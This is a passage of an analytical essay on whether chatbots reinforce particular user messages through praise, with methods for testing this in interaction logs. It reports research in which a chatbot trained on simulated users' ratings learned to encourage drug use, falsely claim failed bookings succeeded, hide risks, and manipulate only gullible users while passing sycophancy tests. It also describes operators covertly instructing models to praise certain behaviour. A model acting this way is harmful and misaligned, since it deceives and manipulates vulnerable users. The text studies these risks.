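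Judging the system by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. A therapy chatbot that learned at the start that a man approved of his unhealthy habits of thought would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so restrictive that doing nothing was the system's best option in many situations.

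Short horizons have risks too. A system that optimizes only for the next step will serve clickbait, because people click on it now and are annoyed only later. A system with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. OpenAI's plan to emphasize long-term satisfaction could similarly discourage flattery that people tire of, but it would also give the system more credit for changes in users that make them easier to satisfy.

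This reasoning shows which behavior would earn the most reward, but training might not produce it. For a system to learn that praise leads to more moral messages, it has to try praise during training, and the praise has to be linked to ratings several turns later, amid everything else that affects what people write. Dezfouli and colleagues did train an adversary to steer people's choices, but those choices were between two buttons, and the adversary first practiced on a simulation. A conversation allows far more possible replies, and their effects are harder to trace.

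### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from user ratings. (This is not the Williams who studied politeness to robots.) Other language models simulated the users, following prompts about how to react. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the researchers collected its conversations, selected those with the best and worst ratings, and trained it to produce more replies like the best and fewer like the worst.

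| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip or a table | Hearing that the booking had worked | To claim success after the booking tool had failed |
| Deciding whether to do something risky | Having done it, since they then had a good experience | To leave out the dangers, so that more of them did it |
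| Discussing politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a chef who had promised his wife he would stay off heroin asked about taking a little before a critic's visit, and the chatbot called it a great idea.

Williams and colleagues then changed the personal-problem setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful support. The chatbot could read a note about each user's history and character, and it learned to behave badly with the 2% and normally with everyone else. In one of their examples, two men sent the same message about shouting at an assistant cook and snapping at their wives. The notes suggested that one man was independent and the other gullible. The chatbot encouraged the independent man to look for the causes of his anger and told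 the gullible one to assert his dominance.

This chatbot scored no differently from the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety data into the training did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but when handling bookings, the chatbot stopped lying about failures and instead began talking users out of booking.

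These results make selective approval more plausible. If a model can learn from ratings to respond differently to gullible and independent people, it can presumably learn to respond differently to moral and practical messages. However, selecting people is different from selecting messages. If a chatbot encourages a gullible man in everything he writes, its approval doesn't depend on what he writes, even though it treats him differently from other people.

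The risky decisions come closest to the two-turn example, because the chatbot gained later ratings by changing what the user did first. But it did this by withholding information, which is persuasion rather than reinforcement. The simulated users had no habits that rewards could build up over weeks, and their reactions depended on the researchers' prompts. The experiment is therefore evidence of what training can do to a model, but it does not establish whether the resulting replies would change what a person writes.

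It also provides little support for the argument about long horizons. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect long-horizon influence to become more effective as methods improve. This is reasonable, but for now the argument for selective reinforcement over long conversations is mainly theoretical.

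Some companies optimize for real users' reactions. Williams and colleagues cite public information about the companion apps Chai and Replika, and observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimize this way. These cases are few, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable people to begin with.

### An operator who chooses what to reward

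A company that builds a service on someone else's model could make it reinforce selectively without training it. The company writes standing instructions for the model, known as a system prompt. These could tell the model to respond warmly and ask a follow-up question whenever a user talks about buying something, and otherwise to answer briefly. OpenAI also used a system prompt to change its model's behavior in April 2025, when a stopgap edit quickly reduced much of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

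The possibility that an operator instructs the model to praise certain user behavior requires fewer assumptions than the others. The operator chooses the response class, and current models can recognize it and follow the instruction. Amazon did something similar openly when it had Alexa praise people for saying "please". It remains uncertain whether covert praise would change adults' conversations enough to justify the risk of exposure, because an instruction written in plain words can leak.

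In the European Union, such an operator might be breaking the law. Under certain conditions, the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), the technique must be able to materially distort people's behavior. It must also impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that may cause significant harm.

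Visible praise may not count as a technique beyond consciousness if users see the praise but don't notice what it depends on. The hidden rule might instead qualify as deceptive. The harm requirement is probably the bigger obstacle, because it's hard to see significant harm in someone writing more about moral problems. Such harm would be easier to see if the system rewarded a gambler for talking about the next bet.

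The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. They mention reinforcement schedules, but under a separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the example is a game that analyzes children's behavior to create "personalised and unpredictable rewards through addictive reinforcement schedules" and so encourages compulsive play. The concern in that example is how much children play rather than what they say.

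Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines also permit "lawful persuasion". A system is likely to be engaged in this if it operates transparently, allows free and informed consent, and complies with other laws. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that, under the guidelines, companion systems that aim to engage users without manipulation or deception are unlikely to cause significant harm. An operator who breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

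California nearly regulated reward schedules directly. A July 2025 analysis of the state's companion chatbot bill, California Legislature's *SB 243*, lists a duty to take reasonable steps against rewards on a "variable reinforcement schedule", meaning at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. Lawmakers dropped this rule before passing the bill. The Decoder's *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots* reports that earlier versions would have prohibited reward systems such as unlockable content. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) lists the enacted law's duties, such as suicide-prevention protocols and break reminders for minors, and none concerns rewards.

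Even the abandoned rule would have missed the most selective systems, because it addressed what makes a product compelling, not what makes it favor one kind of message. If praise counts as a reward, a chatbot that praised every moral message and no other would have the highest possible contingency, a ΔP of 1, but its rewards would be perfectly predictable. A chatbot that praised a random 75% of all messages would reward users on a variable schedule, even though its ΔP would be zero.

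Oregon and Washington have since passed chatbot laws. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) reports that they take effect on January 1, 2027 and extend regulation to engagement and design. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques when they know that a user is a minor or direct the chatbot at minors. The listed techniques include simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to end a conversation, and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". The provision on praise would apply to a chatbot that flatters a child about everything, but perhaps not to one that praises sparingly and always for the same kind of message.

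## Measuring reinforcement in interaction logs

If a chat system praises one kind of message more than others, its interaction log will contain the evidence, whether an operator asked for this or training produced it by accident. The log stores each user's messages and the system's replies, with the times and the model version. A researcher can use it to check whether praise depended on what users wrote, and whether they then wrote more of what had been praised. Measuring the praise is fairly easy, but measuring its effect is much harder, because someone absorbed in a subject may write well about it, get praise, and keep writing about it for other reasons.

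### From messages to numbers

Suppose a researcher suspects that an assistant reinforces messages in which users set out a moral view. The analysis has five steps:

1. Define the response class before looking at any replies, with examples and rulings on borderline cases.
2. Label each user message as a target message or not.
3. Label each reply for approval.
4. Calculate ΔP for each model version, and for each user who has written enough.
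5. Test whether, within each user's history, more target messages follow approved target messages than unapproved ones.

A researcher has to define the class first because there are so many possible classes. Someone who tries 40 of them at the usual 5% significance level can expect about two to look reinforced or suppressed by chance. One safeguard is to use categories that somebody else devised for another purpose. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) lists 57 types of request, developed from 1,193 real conversations and grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes, such as information seeking and social interaction. It classifies what users visibly do, not why they do it, which suits a test of reinforcement. It doesn't cover subject matter, so the researcher would still have to add a label for moral topics.

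Vennemeyer and colleagues have already developed a method for measuring praise in replies. A language model labels each sentence of a reply as praise for the person ("You're brilliant"), praise for the process ("You thought through this carefully"), praise for the outcome ("That's a strong argument") or no praise. It also rates the strength of any praise, with "That's correct" near the bottom of the scale, and the ratings add up to a score for the reply. "I understand why you feel that way" doesn't count as praise, because it accepts a feeling without evaluating the user.

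The figures quoted earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 exclude praise that the user's contribution deserved. A study of reinforcement should include this praise, since it may reinforce just as well. It should also record agreement, sympathy and restatement separately, because any of these could be a reinforcer too.

Vennemeyer and colleagues checked the labels with Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

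$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The language model agreed with the human labels at κ = 0.693, while the two human labelers agreed with each other at 0.624. If labelers would agree 70% of the time by chance because most sentences contain no praise, a κ of 0.693 means that the model and the human labels agree about 91% of the time. The model did less well (0.621) than the humans (0.750) at rating the strength of praise, so a yes-or-no label is probably safer.

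Labeling errors usually make ΔP look smaller than it is. If the labeler catches 80% of approving replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a true ΔP of 0.65 will appear as 0.49. But errors that depend on the subject of the message can make ΔP appear positive when it is actually zero. Suppose the system praises 30% of both moral and practical messages. Among replies without praise, the labeler wrongly flags 15% of those to moral messages, because sympathy sounds like praise, but only 5% of those to practical ones. The measured ΔP will then be 0.07. Researchers should therefore hide the user's message from the labeler and check a sample of labels by hand for each kind of message.

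A real ΔP may not show which feature of a message draws the praise. Moral messages, for example, may get more praise only because they are longer. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers took real conversations between people and an assistant during a game, had a language model rewrite a single user message, and replayed the conversation to see how the assistant's next turn changed. The rewrites shifted the assistant's response in the predicted direction with four assistant models from three providers.

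A researcher studying praise could rewrite practical messages as moral ones of the same length. If 45 of 200 rewrites drew praise when the original had not, and 15 drew none when the original had, the rewriting would have raised the chance of praise by (45 − 15)/200, or 0.15, and message length could not explain the increase.

### The regression

The last step is to test whether approval changes what people write later. The user's opening message in her next conversation is a better measure of this than her next message in the same conversation, because she opens a new conversation without a question from the assistant to answer. Her next message in the same conversation usually continues the same subject and often answers such a question. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found that ChatGPT suggested a direction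 in about 43% of turns, and that users followed it in 18.3% of all turns. If approving replies also tend to end with a question about the user's moral dilemma, the question alone could produce another moral message.

A regression can then estimate the effect of approval while allowing for other influences:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(T_{i,k+1}=1) = \alpha_i + \gamma T_{ik} + \delta A_{ik} + \beta\,(T_{ik} \times A_{ik}) + \theta_{\text{topic}} + f(\text{time}) + \mu_{\text{version}}$$

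The left side is the log-odds that user *i* opens conversation *k* + 1 with a target message. *T* is 1 if a conversation opens with a target message and 0 otherwise, and *A* is 1 if the reply to that opening contains approval. The user effect *α* represents how often the user writes target messages regardless of approval. The last three terms account for the topic of conversation *k*, changes over time that affect all users, and differences between model versions.

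The effect of approval is *δ* after an ordinary message and *δ* + *β* after a target message. If approval reinforces the messages it follows, *δ* + *β* should be positive and *δ* should be zero or negative, since praise for practical messages should produce more practical messages. If both effects are positive and about equal, approval after either kind of message makes people more willing to moralize. A *δ* + *β* of about 0.14 would raise the chance of a target message from 30% to 33%.

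The user effects are necessary, but they introduce a bias when histories are short. If a user opens 20 conversations in random order, ten of them with moral messages, then nine of the other 19 are moral after a moral opening, so the next one is moral 47% of the time. After a practical opening, the next one is moral 53% of the time (ten of 19). A moral message therefore seems to make another less likely, although the order is random. With 200 conversations, half of them moral, the gap shrinks to half a percentage point. This bias, named after the economist Stephen Nickell, distorts *γ* directly and can also affect the estimates for approval.

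*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) shows how much such adjustments can change a result. In conversations with simulated users, one kind of user message appeared 42% of the time after a particular kind of assistant message, compared with 30% otherwise. This 12-point gap fell to about two points when the researchers compared messages within conversations and took the previous label into account. They cite Nickell's bias and treat even the smaller gap as descriptive, not causal.

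The term for the model version may also be inadequate if the assistant has a memory, because a chatbot that adapts to each user, as *The User-In-Context Framework* describes, can present different contingencies to two people on the same version. A researcher could estimate ΔP separately for each period of a user's history, or start with users who have switched memory off.

### A correlation with no reinforcement

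Even with all these terms, the regression can show an effect of approval where there is none. Like the study of outraged tweets, it does not account for events in one person's life, such as a quarrel at work that lasts for weeks.

This becomes a serious problem if the assistant also praises users more as their interest grows. Suppose the woman in our example is absorbed in a moral problem on some days. On those days she writes careful messages, the assistant praises 80% of them, and her next conversation is about morality 70% of the time, whether or not the assistant praised her. On ordinary days, the assistant praises 20% of her messages about morality, and her next conversation is about morality 30% of the time, again regardless of praise.

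| | Praised moral messages | Next conversation moral | Unpraised moral messages | Next conversation moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed days | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Ordinary days | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All days | 100 | 62 (62%) | 100 | 38 (38%) |

Over all days, a moral conversation follows 62% of praised messages but only 38% of unpraised ones, even though praise has no effect in this example. A user effect would not remove the difference, because every message comes from the same person. Separating the two kinds of day would remove it, but the log doesn't record how absorbed she was. Message length might be a rough substitute.

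As on social media, users who leave can distort the result. If the woman takes her moral problem to a friend or another chatbot whenever the assistant seems unenthusiastic about it, the log will contain few moral conversations after unpraised messages, which will make it look as if praise had encouraged them. Researchers should at least report how often people leave after praised and unpraised messages.

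Lexical alignment can cause errors in the program that labels user messages. If the program looks for moral words that are common in approving replies, users who merely repeat those words will seem to be moralizing more. Copying a chatbot's general style may be less of a problem. *Mind the Style* (2026) found little sign that users became friendlier, more direct or wordier to match the chatbot in short, task-focused chats. But players in the picture game described earlier clearly adopted individual words. The program should therefore label messages by what they are about rather than by which words they contain.

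### Better comparisons

The best remedy is to randomize the approval rule, so that it can't depend on a user's mood or interests. But the user still partly shapes the conversation that follows. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine researchers assigning a therapist and an internet troll to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist soon calms the conversation down, while the troll makes it worse, so the same assigned treatment leads to very different conversations.

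Praise would work the same way. Under a rule that favors moral messages, people who moralize a lot receive the most praise. Comparing heavily praised users with lightly praised ones would therefore reintroduce the confounding that randomization was meant to remove. Researchers need to compare everyone assigned to one rule with everyone assigned to the other.

Researchers could instead randomly decide after each target message whether the assistant approves. This would estimate how a single compliment affects the user's next conversation. But if reinforcement builds up over dozens of compliments, assigning each user an approval rule for several weeks is more likely to reveal it.

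Without a randomized experiment, the next best evidence comes from chance variation in the system's replies. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same message might get praise on one attempt and none on another. A researcher with the exact model, instructions and settings could generate 20 replies to each logged message and count how many contain praise. The researcher could then take messages with about the same chance of praise and compare those that received it in the log with those that did not. In the table above, this would mean comparing absorbed days only with other absorbed days, which would remove the false effect.

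Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of the chance, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the chance is 50%. Lucky replies may also differ in other ways, for example by being longer. Researchers should not rely on replies that users asked the system to regenerate, because users do this when they dislike the first reply.

Model updates are a weaker source of evidence. An update may change ΔP, but it usually also changes how accurate, long or friendly the replies are, and users react to the novelty too. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that 246 people varied their phrasing much more when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although most had previously settled into fixed habits. These people chose to switch, and may have been in the mood to experiment. An update would be far more informative if the company gave it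 to a random half of its users first.

With any of these methods, the strongest sign of reinforcement is extinction, a decline in the behavior once praise no longer depends on it. Growing interest can explain why a user writes more and more about morality, but not why she stops soon after the praise does. The decline should also be greatest among users whose praise depended most on moral content. But users with unusually high shares of moral messages would tend to fall back toward the average anyway, so they should be compared with users who had equally high shares and whose praise did not change.

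OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model more flattering, would make a poor test because it lasted only a few days, which gave users little time to form a habit that could then fade.

### How many users it takes

Suppose the approval rule raises the share of target messages from 30% to 33%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, a study needs about 3,800 independent messages in each of two groups:

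$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.33 \times 0.67)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

Messages from the same person aren't independent, however. If each user contributes 20 messages and the correlation between them is 0.1, the required number of messages rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each group then needs about 11,000 messages from 550 users.

Longer histories reduce the number of users needed only up to a point. With 200 messages per user, the study would still need about 400 users per group, and more messages could not bring that number below 380. Labeling errors increase the number needed. If the labeler catches 80% of target messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the three-point difference shrinks to 2.25 points and the study needs about 920 users per group.

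If each user spends half of the study under each rule, stable differences between people cancel out. About 340 users in total would then be enough, with 20 correctly labeled messages each. But this assumes that the effect of one rule disappears as soon as the other begins, which is unlikely if habits take time to fade. A gap between the two periods would help.

A company with millions of users could easily reach these numbers, but academics would find it harder because they have to recruit every participant. An observational study would need many more users because it has to divide them by topic, time and model version.

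### What published studies could identify

None of the published log studies covered here has carried out the whole procedure. Several have measured whether people change how they use chatbots at all. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Individuals changed very little, although the user population as a whole changed considerably. For example, the sentences in individuals' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, while the change across all users was about three times as large. Most of the larger change came from new users, who behaved differently from the start.

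Hicke and Tomlinson found few consistent changes in what individuals wrote about across 30 subject areas. This is some evidence against strong reinforcement of the same subjects in most people, which should have produced such changes. But their categories are broad, and an average can hide users who move in opposite directions. Copilot users also pursued about 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject over time. Reinforcement could explain this narrowing, but so could users learning what the tool was good for.

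By contrast, Karnam and colleagues' participants discussed a wider variety of topics after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Compared with the GPT-3.5 period, health took up a 33% larger share of conversations and programming a 52% smaller one. Other things in these people's lives changed along with the model, so the figures can't show that GPT-4o encouraged talk about health. People who use ChatGPT more often will also tend to cover more topics.

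Hicke and Tomlinson's result is also a reason to be cautious about studies that compare different people. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share in which users left the requested action implicit rose by 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. That is plausible, but the people who wrote the 2025 prompts may have written this way from the beginning.

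Zhu and colleagues followed individuals across about 140,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Most people's phrasing settled within three to five conversations. People who had asked the chatbot to "help" in their first five conversations were far more likely to use the word later, with an odds ratio of 109. Zhu and colleagues included a separate baseline for each user and concluded that early use has an effect beyond people's existing habits.

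That conclusion is doubtful, because whether someone said "help" early on is a fixed fact about that person. A habitual "help" user says it both early and late. The regression can separate the two explanations only if early use is unrelated to the user's underlying habits, which is the point in dispute. Zhu and colleagues say that their data can't support causal claims. They also did not measure how the chatbot responded to the phrasing, so even an effect of early habits would not be evidence of reinforcement.

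Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They suspect that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with added authority and so make them harder to change. To test this, they arranged the ideas in WildChat messages in a tree and measured diversity by how closely related two randomly chosen ideas were. They looked for sudden changes in the diversity trend when WildChat switched to a new version of GPT. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could study.

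The results for individual users were weaker. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity showed declines after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The longer trends also conflicted, with the diversity of such ideas falling in GPT-4 conversations and rising in GPT-3.5 ones. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

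Even if the updates did narrow people's ideas, approval may not have been the cause. Users might have repeated ideas that the new version supplied, or used it for different tasks. The study didn't measure approval, so it can't estimate ΔP or connect a change in someone's writing to the replies that person received.

The most relevant logs come from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* applies 28 labels, including several for approval, to 391,562 messages from their chats. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within its next three messages.

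That is evidence of contingency, but not of its effect. The link between romantic messages and longer conversations has the same weakness as the example in the table, since people who are already attached to a chatbot may both write romantically and stay longer. Some labels are also inaccurate. The researchers checked the 133 messages that the labeling model had marked as violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

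In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same messages to study how users and chatbots influence each other. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. They estimated how the user's and the chatbot's messages each affected the other's later messages and their own. The model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages were associated with about 1.5 times the odds that the user's next message would be delusional. Any one message lost half its effect within a single user turn.

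This goes further than a simple correlation because the model accounts for the user's earlier messages. But something outside the record, such as a sleepless night, could affect both sides of the conversation. The labels may also create some of the apparent influence. The labeling model processed each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply may have made it more likely to label the user's next message delusional. About a third of the user messages it flagged were not delusional according to most human raters.

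Mehta and colleagues also tested for influence in general, which is broader than reinforcement. If the chatbot reinforced delusional statements, its agreement should have had a larger effect after the user had made one than when the chatbot brought up the idea itself. In the regression above, *β* measures this difference, but the four effects don't include it. They plan to release their labels, so somebody else could check for it.

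### Public datasets and company records

Much of this research depends on a few public datasets, which lack some of what the procedure needs.

| Source | How it identifies a person | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users chose to share | Usually not at all | Long histories and ordinary conversations |
| WildChat | Scrambled internet address | Reliable identities and typical users |
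| Histories donated by users | Account | People unwilling to donate, and control over replies |
| Company logs | Account or browser | Access for outsiders |

WildChat is large, but about 95% of its users had only one conversation, according to Karnam and colleagues. Two people on the same network may be counted as one user, or one person who changes networks as two. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat overrepresents very active users and includes many automated requests, which aren't conversations. Users also agreed in advance to share what they wrote, which may have affected what they were willing to say.

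Donated histories avoid that problem because people wrote the messages without expecting to share them. Karnam and colleagues asked their 300 participants to use their right under European privacy law to request a copy of their ChatGPT data. The files include the time of each message, the model that answered it and any ratings the user gave. The participants had been active for about two years on average, long enough to look for slow changes.

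A company has the same information about all of its users, along with the standing instructions behind each reply. It can also regenerate replies and randomize the approval rule. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are in the best position to run such experiments, but that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. For instance, an extension could remove praise from randomly selected replies to test for extinction.

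### Awareness and consent

Like social media records, logs can't show whether users noticed the reinforcement, so researchers have to ask them and link the answers to each person's logs. This is practical, since Karnam and colleagues collected both survey answers and chat histories from their participants, although their questions were about how and why people used chatbots.

The awareness questions proposed earlier for the missing experiment would work here too, with some changes. They should appear outside the chat, because an assistant with memory might otherwise change its behavior in response to them. They should also use the participant's history, for example by showing her two of her old messages and asking which one the assistant praised.

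Interaction logs contain very private material. Karnam and colleagues' participants revealed personal data in 35% of their conversations, often about family and friends, who had not agreed to take part. The researchers obtained explicit consent, did not collect the file with profile details, and plan to delete the data within three years of finishing the research. Mehta and colleagues will release only yes-or-no labels. Such labels would be enough for much of the procedure described here if they came with the message order and the model version.

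Consent is harder when researchers control the praise. If they tell people in advance that the assistant will praise their moral opinions, everyone will be aware of the contingency, but if they say nothing, they are trying to change people's behavior without permission. A reasonable compromise is to ask people to agree to unspecified changes in the assistant's style, explain the exact rule afterwards, and let them withdraw their data. The rewarded behavior should also be harmless, such as discussing the moral side of the news. Mehta and colleagues rejected an experiment on delusions as unethical.
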